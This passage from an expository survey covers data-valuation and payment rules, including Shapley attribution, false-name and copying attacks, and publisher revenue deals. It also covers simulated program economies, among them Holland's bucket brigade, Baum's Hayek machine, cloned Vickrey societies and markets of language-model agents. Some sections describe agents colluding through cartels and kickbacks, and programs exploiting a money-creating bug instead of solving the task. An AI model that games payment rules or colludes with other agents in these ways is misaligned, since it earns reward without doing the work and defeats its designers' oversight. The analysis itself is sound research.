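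Wang and colleagues tested the rule with four painters (Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt). The painter whose style the picture resembled received the largest share. For a medical abstract, the two medical text collections earned the most and Wikipedia earned a little. A collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative value, which the scheme would round up to zero.

Wang and colleagues also had a model generate logos for Coca-Cola and DHL after training it on the logos of four other brands. The four owners' shares came out nearly equal, a result the researchers consider sensible. But percentages don't show how small the underlying values are, so four owners who contributed almost nothing would still divide the whole payment. Wang and colleagues list the use of ratios as a problem for later work.

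The developer normally decides how much money the data owners share. Wang and colleagues suggest instead treating the developer as a party without whom nobody earns anything, like the builder in the earlier example. In the case of A and B above, the owners would then get 50 cents of each dollar instead of 30.

*AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) divides revenue from a generated picture among training images, models, prompts and the effort of the people who tune and combine models. It treats production as a series of stages and calculates Shapley values within each. It scores a group of contributors by how closely the images the group can produce resemble the finished picture, as measured by CLIP, an image-comparison model. A contributor's value then shrinks with its distance from the finished picture, by about 10 per cent one stage back and 20 per cent three stages back.

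Working stage by stage keeps the calculation small, since a stage rarely has more than ten contributors. The builder can also add together the weights of small add-on models instead of retraining for every group.

CLIP scores almost any two images as somewhat similar, so useless contributors still earn a little. AME corrects for this by discounting contributors that achieve little on their own. In one test, a clay-animation model had barely affected the picture. The plain Shapley value gave it 5 per cent of the credit for its stage, AME gave it 1.2 per cent, and 100 volunteers gave it 1 per cent on average. AME and the volunteers both gave more than 60 per cent to the person who had combined the models.

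For a picture with eleven contributors, Shi and colleagues report that AME had an error of 0.104 against the volunteers' ratings, compared with 0.168 for the plain Shapley value. The comparison favors AME because Shi and colleagues tuned its settings to volunteers' ratings. Their breakdown by component also gives an error of only 0.115 for the same picture without AME's corrections. Agreement with onlookers tests whether shares seem fair, not whether contributors can gain by cheating.

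### Copies, and who gains from them

Wang and colleagues assume that owners are honest, and they name copying as an open weakness. How the product worth 90 is divided depends heavily on which accounts share in it. If A submits its data a second time under a false name, four accounts can join in any order. The builder adds 90 unless it joins first, so it receives three-quarters of the total. Each supplier account adds 90 only when the builder joins first and that account joins second, which happens one time in twelve.

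| | Builder | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| A submits its data twice | 67.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Builder plants the copy itself | 75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Suppliers alone share a fixed 90, honestly | – | 45 | 45 |
| Suppliers alone share a fixed 90, A submits twice | – | 60 | 30 |

When the builder is one of the claimants, A gains nothing from its copy, and a third account would reduce its total to 13.5. The builder gains 7.5 from A's copy and would gain 15 by planting a copy itself. If it plants eight copies, it collects about 88 of the 90 and leaves A and B with less than 1 each. Copies shift payment to the builder because they make every supplier look easier to replace, while nobody can replace the builder.

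The party that divides the payment may thus gain from fakes. A builder responsible for screening out duplicates would lose money by doing it well.

If the suppliers' pot is fixed in advance, the builder no longer gains or loses from A's copies, but A now gains 15 at B's expense. Wang and colleagues' royalty share works this way when the developer sets the owners' portion first. The builder can still cheat by posing as a supplier and planting one copy, which would earn it 30 of the 90.

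### Splitting a dataset

A supplier earns more by splitting its data across accounts when the pieces are useful only together. Suppose a product worth 90 needs the data of both A and B, and they share the whole sum equally, getting 45 each. If A registers half of its data under another name, the product needs all three accounts, each account gets 30, and A collects 60.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, use this case to prove an impossibility. No rule can pay every account exactly its Shapley value and also leave suppliers with nothing to gain from extra accounts. The proof is short, because the Shapley value fixes the payments both before and after the split, and A earns more after it. If a product needs all of $n$ suppliers and one of them splits into $k$ accounts, its pay rises by a factor of

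$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

With ten suppliers and three accounts, that is 2.5 times its honest pay. Charging for each account would limit the damage. In the example with A and B, A's second account brings in 15, so an identity check that costs A more than 15 would deter A from opening it.

The same arithmetic applies when one party openly fills several roles. Suppose a picture needs a base model, someone to tune it and a set of training images, all equally indispensable. A company that provides both the model and the tuning would get two-thirds of the revenue if the scheme counts the two roles separately, as AME does, but half if the scheme counts the company as one contributor.

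One way to remove the gain from splitting is to replace the exact Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which averages a party's contribution over all the groups it could join, counting every group equally. In the example, A and B each get 45 before the split. After it, each of the three accounts gets 22.5, so A's two accounts still get 45 in total. But the payments then add up to only 67.5. If the builder scales them up to pay out the whole 90, A gets 60 again.

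### Clustering similar data

Under Burnat and Davidson's proposal, the builder compares all submitted items, links those that are nearly identical, and treats each linked cluster as one contributor, represented by a single copy. It then calculates each cluster's value and divides it among the accounts that supplied the cluster. Extra accounts earn their owner nothing more if they change neither the clusters nor the owner's total portion of each one.

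They tested this on a benchmark called DataMarket-Gym. Eight simulated suppliers held 60 examples each, and one of them cheated. The table shows the cheat's total pay as a multiple of its honest pay, averaged over 50 runs:

| Attack | Shapley value for each account | Similar items clustered | True owners known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies spread over false accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Slightly altered copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
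| Data split into three accounts, no overlap | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Clustering makes copying unprofitable but does not deter splitting, because the pieces of a split dataset do not resemble each other. The builder needs evidence about the accounts, such as identity documents, licences or payment details, to detect a split.

Clustering too loosely can make cheating more profitable. With a loose similarity threshold, the builder merges honest suppliers who happen to have similar data, and in the benchmark this raised the gain from splitting from 1.60 to 1.84. In another test, the builder linked unrelated items 40 per cent of the time and divided each cluster's value equally among its accounts. The cheating supplier then earned 2.46 times its honest pay, more than it would have earned with no defence.

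The right threshold also depends on the material. On a scale where 1 means identical, the defence worked for one set of photographs at 0.90 and above. For news articles it worked at 0.90 and below, but at 0.95 it missed altered copies. Burnat and Davidson propose a way to estimate the safe range in advance, which worked on a set of photographs they had kept aside for testing. The amount of computation remains a problem when most items are unique, because the number of clusters then approaches the number of items.

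Even perfect clustering cannot show who owns the accounts because, as Burnat and Davidson point out, two accounts with identical data look the same whether one firm owns both or two independent firms do. In the product worth 90, clustering A with B would give the builder 45 and the pair 45, as though the suppliers had merged and stopped competing. An equal split within the cluster gives each supplier 22.5. If the builder then plants a copy and claims a third of the cluster's share, it gets 15 on top of its own 45, for a total of 60. Clustering stops the copy from changing the builder's own share, but the builder still profits from the copy unless somebody else checks who owns the accounts.

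### Sabotage during the retraining

Some companies train a model together while each keeps its data private on its own computers, even during the extra training runs that measure each company's contribution. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company can exploit this.

Suppose each company's data is split into several blocks and the server calculates a Shapley value for each. A company's total then rises with the scores of groups in which it holds more than its usual share of the blocks, and falls with the scores of groups in which it holds less. An attacking company uses extra data to raise the scores that help it and corrupts its data to lower the others. The joint model is already finished by then, so its quality doesn't suffer and nobody has an obvious reason to be suspicious.

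Zheng and colleagues tried the attack with three companies in 90 runs, in settings where the companies held different records, different fields of information, or both. The attacker's measured value rose by:

| Valuation rule | Different records | Different fields | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Banzhaf value | 348% | 81% | 262% |
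| Beta Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out figures are so large mainly because the honest values were close to zero. Under the Shapley value, every point the attacker gained came from the other two companies. The buyer can also lose if it uses the values to choose data. In the first setting, when the server kept only the two blocks with the highest Shapley values, the attack cut the model's accuracy from 89.9 to 83.5 per cent.

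Zheng and colleagues' remedy, Truth-Shapley, calculates each company's value only from groups that include all of its data or none of it. When a group includes the company's data, a better score can only raise the company's pay, so it has no reason to corrupt any of its data. A second calculation divides the company's value among its blocks. Zheng and colleagues prove that this makes honesty the best strategy in the weaker, Bayesian sense, and that no other rule has the same set of fairness properties.

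The proof assumes that each company believes its real dataset is the best it could use. A company that has learned what the test questions look like might know of a better one. The guarantee also depends on each company having only one account. If one company holds two of three accounts, it gains when a model trained on data from one of its accounts and the third account scores badly, so it again has a reason to sabotage that run.

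### Whether suppliers state their true costs

Collecting data costs money, sharing it may expose secrets, and only the supplier knows the true cost of both. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, study a market that buys more from suppliers who report lower costs. In their simulation with one buyer and three suppliers, a supplier whose true cost is 5 does best by reporting 8 if the buyer pays Shapley values, and 9 if it pays leave-one-out values.

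Exaggerating costs is profitable because of how the buyer reacts. When a supplier reports a higher cost, the buyer buys less of its data and makes up part of the shortfall from rivals. Leave-one-out pays the supplier according to the quality of the resulting model, so the supplier is in effect paid partly for its rivals' data. Its pay therefore falls by less than the expense it saves by selling less.

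The Clarke-Groves payment rule corrects this by subtracting the rivals' costs. When two suppliers have identical data, it works like the earlier auction that pays the lower bidder its rival's bid. If A's cost is 20 and B's is 30, A sells for 30. Leave-one-out would pay A nothing, so A would refuse to sell.

Fan and colleagues show that another classical rule, due to Myerson, pays suppliers the least possible while still getting them to take part and report truthfully. The two rules are the same when the buyer can choose quantities freely. Both require working out what the model would have been like without each supplier, which is expensive.

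All of this assumes that everyone knows how much the buyer benefits from the data. Fan and colleagues prove that if this benefit is private, no scheme can be truthful, voluntary, efficient and free of outside subsidy at once. The benefit is normally private in a delegated chain, since the builder usually knows better than anyone else how a dataset affected the model.

### Who controls the measure

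In *Delegated Classification*, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023) study a similar problem one level up the chain, where a client pays a builder to train a model and the builder may secretly skimp on data. The client can base payment on the model's accuracy because it measures that accuracy itself, on test examples it keeps private. Under fairly mild assumptions about how accuracy improves with more data, the best contract pays the whole budget if accuracy reaches a threshold and nothing otherwise.

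Suppliers at the bottom of the chain have no such protection if the builder chooses the test. Suppose A's data raises accuracy on medical questions by 20 points, and B's does the same for legal questions. If the test has equal numbers of medical and legal questions, each supplier contributes 10 points and gets 45 of a pot of 90. If four questions in five are legal, A contributes 4 points and gets 18, while B gets 72. A builder that partly owns B could choose the second test without planting data or opening false accounts. The client would not notice, because the model is the same in both cases.

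Truthful auctions don't remove this power. Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues rank suppliers by stated cost divided by the product of a quality score and an estimated contribution, and the lowest ratio wins. They pay each winner the highest cost it could have stated and still won. Suppose the buyer needs one dataset and both suppliers have an estimated contribution of 10. A has a cost of 20 and a quality score of 0.8, and B has a cost of 18 and a score of 0.6. A's ratio is 2.5 and B's is 3, so A wins and receives 24. If the buyer lowers A's quality score to 0.7, A still wins but receives only 21. Both suppliers still do best by stating their true costs, but the buyer calculates the scores. Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues call for scores that outsiders can audit, because without them the truthfulness result does little to protect A from being underpaid.

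Shi and colleagues propose that the computers doing the calculations put down a deposit, which they lose if a random check finds cheating. Suppose a job pays 100, faking the computation saves 54, and an auditor checks one job in ten. If a computer caught cheating also loses its pay, the deposit must be more than 440 to deter cheating, though a smaller deposit could be enough if cheating also risks the loss of future work. Such checks can show that a computer followed the formula, but not whether the formula, the test questions or the comparison image favoured someone.

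The client could reduce the builder's power by supplying the test questions for the valuation too. But the builder would still train the models for the different groups, and could take more care over those that leave A out. To rule that out, someone else would have to repeat at least some of the training, which brings back the computation the shortcuts were meant to avoid.

### What AI companies pay publishers

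Several AI companies now share revenue with publishers whose articles contribute to AI search answers. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a $5-a-month subscription called Comet Plus in August 2025. According to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025), publishers receive 80 per cent of the revenue and divide it according to the traffic their content drives. Digiday lists three kinds of traffic: direct visits by people, automated crawling, and visits by AI agents. If all traffic counts equally, a publisher with 1 per cent of it would earn 4 cents a month per subscriber.

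Accounts differ on which revenue funds the pool. According to Axios, only Comet Plus revenue does, while Digiday also includes revenue from Perplexity's Pro and Max subscriptions. Digital Watch's *Publishers set to earn from Comet Plus, Perplexity’s new initiative* mentions a reported pool of $42.5 million and adds that Perplexity had not disclosed its partners or payment structure.

Paying by traffic requires no retraining, and a publisher can't earn more by splitting its site in two, because the same visits earn the same total. But it gives publishers a reason to generate fake visits. A publisher can see visits to its own site in its server records. To check its share, it would also need the size of the pot, the weight of each kind of traffic and every other publisher's figures, which Perplexity holds.

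Google's pilot comes closer to paying for contribution. According to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026), it pays around 100 publishers based on how much their content contributes to Google's AI search features. The article also reports that Google had been expanding the scheme quietly and that some critics doubted it. Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, mentions one publisher that earned more than $1 million in a year and another that received roughly $50,000 to $60,000. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that small and midsize sites receive payments worth less than 0.1 per cent of their advertising revenue.

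Such a wide spread could be fair, since a few publishers may contribute most of the useful material, but publishers are poorly placed to judge. *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that participants find the payments uneven and hard to predict. They also complain that Search Console, Google's reporting tool for websites, makes it difficult to track the payments from month to month. Rijo asks what determines the payout and who can check it. Google runs the search engine and pays the publishers, so it has the same conflict of interest as the builder who picks the test.

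Other arrangements are easier to check but measure less of what each source contributes. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) compares the pilot with Pay Per Crawl and Pay Per Use, two schemes from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and with a marketplace run by Microsoft. It finds that they differ in compensation, owner control and reporting. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) covers a guide by Prebid, an advertising-technology group. At the guide's lowest price, a publisher would earn $1,000 for a million pages. The publisher can check the bill by counting page requests on its own servers. But a page that changed the answer earns as much as one the AI system ignored, and splitting an article into five pages would multiply the fee by five.

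Direct deals avoid measurement. Rijo reports that they pay up to $50 million a year and let publishers keep the full fee, but go mostly to the largest groups. Small publishers lack the bargaining power to get such deals, and a payment of under $1,000 would not cover an audit.

Collective licensing might help with both problems. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo is the first company to take a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers payment for content used in AI search. A collective with many members could afford auditors and demand access to an AI company's records. But it would also be a middle agent, so its members would need a way to audit how it divides the money.

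## Simulated economies in which programs pay programs

Publishers cannot see how an AI company works out their shares, but in a simulated economy a researcher can record every payment, change one rule and rerun the simulation. Computer scientists have built such economies since the 1980s to train systems made of many small programs. A reward often arrives only after a long series of actions, so the system has to work out which earlier actions deserve part of it. One solution is to let the programs pay each other.

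### The bucket brigade

Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes a system of simple rules, each with a condition and an action. Every rule also has a number called its strength, which works like a bank balance. The rules earn and spend strength as follows:

1. Each rule whose condition matches the current situation bids a fraction of its strength for the right to act. More specific rules bid a larger fraction.
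2. The highest bidders act, which changes the situation.
3. Each winner pays its bid, in equal parts, to the rules that set up the situation it needed.
4. If the outside world pays a reward, the rules active at that moment share it equally.

Holland calls each rule a "middleman" because it buys a situation from the rules before it and sells a new one to the rules after it. It pays its suppliers first and earns income one step later, if at all.

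Suppose rules A, B and C must act in that order to earn a reward of 100. Each starts with a strength of 40 and always bids a quarter of its current strength. A has no suppliers, so its payment leaves the system.

| After round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 130 |
| 2 | 40 | 62.5 | 197.5 |
| 3 | 45.6 | 96.3 | 248.1 |
| 10 | 211 | 312 | 380 |
| 30 | 396 | 399 | 400 |

In the first round every bid is 10, so A and B break even and C gains 90. C then bids 32.5 in the second round, which gives B its first profit. B's higher bid in the third round gives A its first profit. Holland estimates that a reward takes about $n$ repetitions to reach a rule $n$ steps back. In the long run every strength approaches 400 and every bid approaches 100, so the whole reward passes back along the chain.

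None of Holland's rules ends up keeping a margin, because a formula sets what each rule pays and makes richer rules pay their suppliers more. The middle agents in the theory of delegation, by contrast, kept a margin because they chose what to offer.

Some free riders also lose under the formula. Suppose a "parasite" rule sends C the signal that B normally sends, but does none of B's work. C still cannot act, because B's work has not created the situation C needs, so the parasite pays its bid and gets nothing back. After a few such losses it can no longer win an auction. Holland leaves aside the case where B and the parasite act at the same moment, which turned out to be a weak point.

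Long chains of rules were another problem. Holland suggested "bridging" rules that stay active throughout a plan, such as going home. A bridging rule collects part of the reward at the end, and the next time the plan starts, it pays some of that reward to the rule that began the plan. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) also addressed credit assignment across long sequences of rules. But according to *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000), systems of Holland's type rarely formed stable chains of more than a few rules.

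### The Hayek machine

Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, proposed a stricter economy called the Hayek machine. It is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices make use of knowledge scattered among many people. One program at a time owns the entire simulated world, and only the owner may act on it, collect a reward from it or sell it.

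At each step the programs bid to own the world. The highest bidder pays the current owner, acts, keeps any reward, and receives the next winning bid. In the version Baum and Durdanovic describe, each program simulates its actions, then bids its estimate of the resulting situation's value, up to its total wealth. The owner can keep the world by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

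Suppose an established program produces a situation that the next buyer will pay 80 for, and competition has pushed the program's own bid up to 80. A newcomer must bid more than 80 to act. If it produces a situation worth 70, it loses more than 10 every time it wins and soon goes broke. If it produces one worth 90, it can bid 85 and earn 5. As long as later buyers price situations correctly, newcomers therefore survive only if they add more value than the program they displace. If a later buyer overpays for a worthless situation, a newcomer can profit from producing it until that buyer runs out of money.

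Rich programs produce altered copies of themselves. The parent provides a copy's starting money and takes about a tenth of its profits. If the copy's wealth falls below the starting amount, the system deletes the copy and returns its remaining money to the parent.

### Why money and ownership matter

Baum and Durdanovic built their simulated economy on three principles: everything has an owner, every trade is voluntary, and whatever one program pays, another receives. They also tested the economy without these principles.

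Conservation of money matters because programs can otherwise profit without solving the task. Suppose a faulty rule charges the buyer 50 but credits the seller with 60. Two programs can then sell the world back and forth, one picking up a block and the other putting it down. Each sale creates 10, so after 20 sales they have gained 200 between them, more than a program earns by solving the task for a reward of 100. Baum and Durdanovic saw similar failures more than once, sometimes because of bugs in their own code. Each time, the programs quickly exploited the free money and stopped cooperating on the task. Taking too much money out of the economy was also harmful. When the researchers raised their tiny tax on computing time too far, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs.

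Unclear ownership causes a different problem, because it lets a rule profit without contributing. In Holland's system, all the rules active when the reward arrives share it equally. Suppose one rule would earn 100 by itself, and a second rule bids 10 to be active at the same time. The second rule receives 50 and gains 40 for doing nothing. If it interferes so badly that the task fails one time in five, it still gains 30 on average, while the average total reward falls from 100 to 80. In the Hayek machine, the second rule would have to buy the world first, and it alone would bear the losses from the failures.

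### Blocks World

The main test was Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks, the first of which is a fixed model. The programs must rearrange the other three stacks, one block at a time, until the second stack matches the model, and then declare that they have finished. For a model of 100 blocks, they receive a reward of 100 if the stacks match when they declare, and nothing otherwise.

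| System | Told how many blocks are correct? | Tallest stacks it could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek machine | Yes | 200 blocks, almost 90% of the time |
| Hayek machine | No | About 50 blocks |
| Hayek machine, winner drawn by lot | Yes | At most 6 blocks |
| Neural network | Yes | About 8 blocks |
| Neural network | No | 4 blocks |

The neural network had an easier version of the task, because the researchers signalled to it when the stack was complete. Genetic programming, which evolves programs without a market, solved 70 per cent of three-block problems and 30 per cent of four-block ones.

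In the successful runs, programs specialised in different parts of the task. Some removed wrong blocks, about a thousand added correct ones, and a few signalled that the task was finished. Only this last group received the reward directly. Later programs paid the others, in chains hundreds of programs long.

The third row is the best evidence that ownership matters, because those runs changed only one rule. Each bidder's chance of winning became proportional to its bid, so the owner could no longer be sure of keeping the world by bidding the most. With this change, the economy did worse than the neural network.

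The machine also had a lot of help from the researchers, who started its training on small problems and, in the best runs, supplied the count of correct blocks. The 1996 version could solve large problems only if it received rewards for partial progress. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that the machine could solve Blocks World problems of any size, but it was again given intermediate rewards, along with some simple features.

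Results on other puzzles were more modest. Over several runs the machine solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in the commercial game Rush Hour, with at most nine in a single run. On Rubik's cube it made progress for a few days and then stopped improving. A payment system can reward a useful program only once it exists, and Baum and Durdanovic explain that each further step needed a longer piece of code, which random changes were unlikely to produce.

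### The cloned Vickrey society

The winning program in the Hayek machine pays its own bid, so a program with no close rival can gain by bidding less than the situation is worth to it. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a second-price (Vickrey) auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

If each program's value were fixed, honest bidding would be its best strategy whatever the others did, as in the earlier auction between two subagents. But a program here earns the immediate reward plus whatever the next program pays, so its value depends on later bids. Chang and colleagues therefore prove the weaker result that truthful bidding is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no program gains by changing its bid while the others remain truthful. When every program bids the true long-run value of its action, the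 most valuable action wins each auction and the society behaves optimally.

The second-price rule can create money, however. Suppose C values a situation at 100 and its nearest rival values it at 20. C bids 100 and pays 20. If the seller, B, receives the highest bid, B gets 80 units that nobody paid. C could bid 500 without paying any more, and B would receive 500. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. Programs that act before B would start bidding for a share of money that did not come from the outside world.

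Their solution gives every program at least one clone with the same abilities. C and its clone both value the situation at 100, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal, and B receives what C pays.

Clones also help discourage overbidding. Suppose one program values a situation at 1 and another values it at 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win instead, so neither gains by changing its bid. Adding clones doesn't strictly rule this out, since a clone would also face the bid of 100. But bids vary at random during training, and when more programs make serious bids, a program that bids 100 will sometimes have to pay far more than the situation is worth.

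Chang and colleagues tested the idea on a row of six positions with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. The programs learned how much to bid for a move to the left or right. The researchers compared several payment rules, with and without clones:

| Winner pays | Seller receives | Without clones | With clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own bid | The same amount | Bids fell close to 0 | The reward spread back along the row |
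| Second-highest bid | The same amount | Bids fell close to 0 | Bids came closest to true values |
| Second-highest bid | Highest bid | Bubble | Bubble |

In the bubbles, the program for moving left outbid the program for moving right, although the reward was on the right. None of the societies without clones found the best policy. The middle rule with clones learned fastest, so the researchers used it for harder tasks. In one of these tasks, the programs had to rotate and shift distorted images of handwritten digits until an existing classifier could classify them correctly, and they succeeded about 93 per cent of the time.

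The theorem does not cover collusion, because it applies only when one program changes its bid at a time. Suppose C's clone agrees to bid 0. C then wins for 20 instead of 100, and the two can share the 80 saved. If the seller receives what the buyer pays, B's income drops from 100 to 20, so B can afford only 20 for the situation it needs. The underpayment spreads back along the chain, as it did in the runs without clones. If the seller receives the highest bid instead, C can bid 500, pay only 20, and take a kickback from B.

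In the digit task, a program and its clone shared the same bidding parameters, so they could not settle into an arrangement where one always bid low. Agents from different companies could learn different strategies and would have a reason to do so.

### Markets of language-model agents

In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) argue for reviving these economies, partly because language models now offer much more capable participants. They propose dividing the simulated world into separate goods, so that a program can buy only the part it needs and many programs can work at once. Bidders would no longer have to value the whole world, but ownership would be harder to define, because a program sees only part of the world and it is not obvious how to translate what it sees into a piece of property. The proposal also assumes that some method exists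 for finding prices that balance supply and demand for many goods, but such prices are often too hard to compute.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a working market that keeps the single owner. Its agents all use the same language model but have different written instructions, which determine when they bid and what they do. As in the Hayek machine, each winner pays the previous one, and agents that run out of money are removed. Every agent also pays a regular rent, so it can't survive by doing nothing. The system creates variants of rich agents by rewriting their instructions, and replaces failed agents with new ones whose instructions have been corrected.

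The system, rather than the agent, sets each newcomer's bid the first time it is eligible to act. The bid is slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees the newcomer one trial, and it never changes after that. The experiment therefore shows how well bankruptcy eliminates bad bids, but it provides little evidence about agents that adjust their bids to make more money.

On a set of mathematics problems, agents limited to short answers went from 15.9 per cent correct to 57.0 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single unrestricted agent. But 57.0 was the best run, and the mean was 43.9, below the single agent. The results for financial research were better, and Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

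| Version | Mean correct | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No variants of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

The test had only 20 questions, so the auction added about one correct answer. Replacing agents had a much larger effect. The payments may still have helped decide which agents to copy or correct, but the table does not show that bidding was a much better way to choose which agent acts.

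Qi and colleagues also prove that an agent that keeps bidding more than its work brings in will eventually go bankrupt if conditions stay stable. The guarantee is weaker for colluding groups. Payments between members cancel out, so bankruptcy removes a group only if it loses money as a whole. Suppose one agent buys a situation for 60, and an honest buyer could earn a reward of 120 from it. The agent's partner would earn only 100 but bids 150 and wins. The seller secretly repays the partner's loss of 50 each time. Together they have paid 60 and collected 100, so they survive, although the total reward has fallen by 20. Qi and colleagues accept that a profitable cartel could persist and even become a monopoly.

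### Managers that issue reward

Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992) organises programs by command instead of trade. A manager sets a task for a sub-manager and rewards it for completing the task. The sub-manager does the same with the level below, and only the lowest level acts on the world.

The reward is a training signal, so the manager loses nothing by giving it out and has no motive to give too little. Like a separate budget for helpers, such reward could lead a manager to give too much in exchange for favours, but here the sub-manager has no way to return a favour. In Dayan and Hinton's test maze, each manager also had only one possible sub-manager at any moment, so it couldn't favour one over another.

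The maze had 32 by 32 squares and a goal in an unknown place. The top manager was responsible for the whole maze, the managers below it for a quarter each, and so on down the hierarchy. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring area or a search of the current one. At first the hierarchy learned more slowly than an ordinary single-level program because it wasted many moves on impossible orders, but later it learned much faster. Dayan and Hinton urge caution about these results because they made little effort to tune either program.

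AIhub's *theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) illustrates the idea with a trip to a friend's house, which involves smaller goals such as putting on shoes and catching a bus. The agent in effect sets goals for another instance of itself. In later neural-network versions, the higher level still decides what to achieve, usually at a slower pace, and the lower level works out how. This suits a system with a single designer, who can create as much reward as training requires, but subagents that have to cover real costs need something they can spend.

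A manager that can give out reward for free can still give the wrong orders. Under a principle called reward hiding, a sub-manager is rewarded for following orders even if they were a mistake, and gets nothing for disobeying, even if it achieves what the manager was supposed to achieve. If the goal is in the east and the manager orders a search in the west, the sub-manager becomes very good at searching the west. If it wanders east and finds the goal, it earns nothing, and the manager doesn't learn from the success either, because managers learn only from moves that followed their orders. In the Hayek machine, by contrast, a program that found the goal by accident would keep the reward and could outbid the others next time.

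Reward hiding lets the lower levels learn useful skills before the top level knows what to do with them. But those levels would serve a manager with harmful goals just as skilfully, and they could not recognise the problem because a sub-manager never learns what its manager was told to do. The level above the manager sees whether it succeeded, but not which orders it gave. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that a sub-manager with more information could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. However, if every sub-manager had that information, each would have to deal with the whole problem, and the hierarchy would lose its purpose.

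When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal after training, they saw a mild case of lower levels obeying outdated orders. The lower levels could still navigate the maze, but the hierarchy could not use that skill until its managers had slowly learned to stop ordering searches at the goal's old location.

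## Learning agents that pay each other

Programs in the Hayek machine spent their own money, while managers in Dayan and Hinton's hierarchy handed out reward without losing any of their own. Later experiments in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can, differ in the same way. Some deduct a payment to another agent from the payer's own reward, while others raise the recipient's reward and leave the payer's unchanged. Only the first kind resembles delegated payment, because a middle agent loses every unit it pays out.

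### Incentives that cost the giver nothing

Learning to reward other agents is hard because a gift of reward changes the recipient's behaviour only over many later games. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, dealt with this delay by building agents with two parts. One part chooses the agent's own actions, and the other, the incentive function, sets the rewards the agent gives others based on what they do. After each game, the recipients adjust their behaviour to the gifts and everyone plays again. Each agent then adjusts its incentive function to raise its own reward from the game. Gifts do not reduce that reward.

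One test was the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Yang and colleagues' version, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting therefore saves a player 1 and makes its partner lose 2 more, so a gift of slightly more than 1 for cooperating is enough to make cooperation the better choice.

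Two agents with incentive functions learned to cooperate. When one of them faced an ordinary learner, it paid the learner to cooperate and kept defecting itself. A partner's cooperation is worth 2 to such an agent, so it could give up to 2 of its own reward without losing out. But the experiment allowed gifts of up to 3 and didn't deduct them from the giver's reward. With the deduction, an agent that gave 3 would end up with −3, which is worse than the −2 it gets when both defect. In a simplified version that Yang and colleagues analysed mathematically, the gift for cooperating grows by the same amount at every step, without limit.

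In a more complex game called Cleanup, apples stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. One agent became the cleaner, while the other collected apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned nearly as much as a pair trained centrally as a team. The incentive function's penalty for giving was only 0.0001 of the amount, so a gift worth two apples counted as 0.0002 of an apple. Late in training, the apple collector also rewarded shots from the cleaning beam that missed the waste. A middle agent that wasted money this way would earn less.

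Yang and colleagues report that larger penalties drive gifts to zero before either side has learned what the gifts achieve. A middle agent gives up the full amount of each payment from the start, so it might never discover that paying helps.

The experiment closest to real payments was an escape game, in which one agent must lose 1 by pulling a lever before another can leave through a door and earn 10. With gifts counted at full cost, the agents came close to the best possible total of 9. But the incentive function learned from the cost at a tenth of its usual rate, and the part of the agent that chose actions did not bear the cost. Ordinary learners that paid in full for each gift solved the game in some runs and failed in others. They also lacked a separate incentive function, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cost. These experiments show that well-aimed rewards can change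 behaviour, but not that an agent would choose to pay them out of its own earnings.

### Gifts out of the giver's own reward

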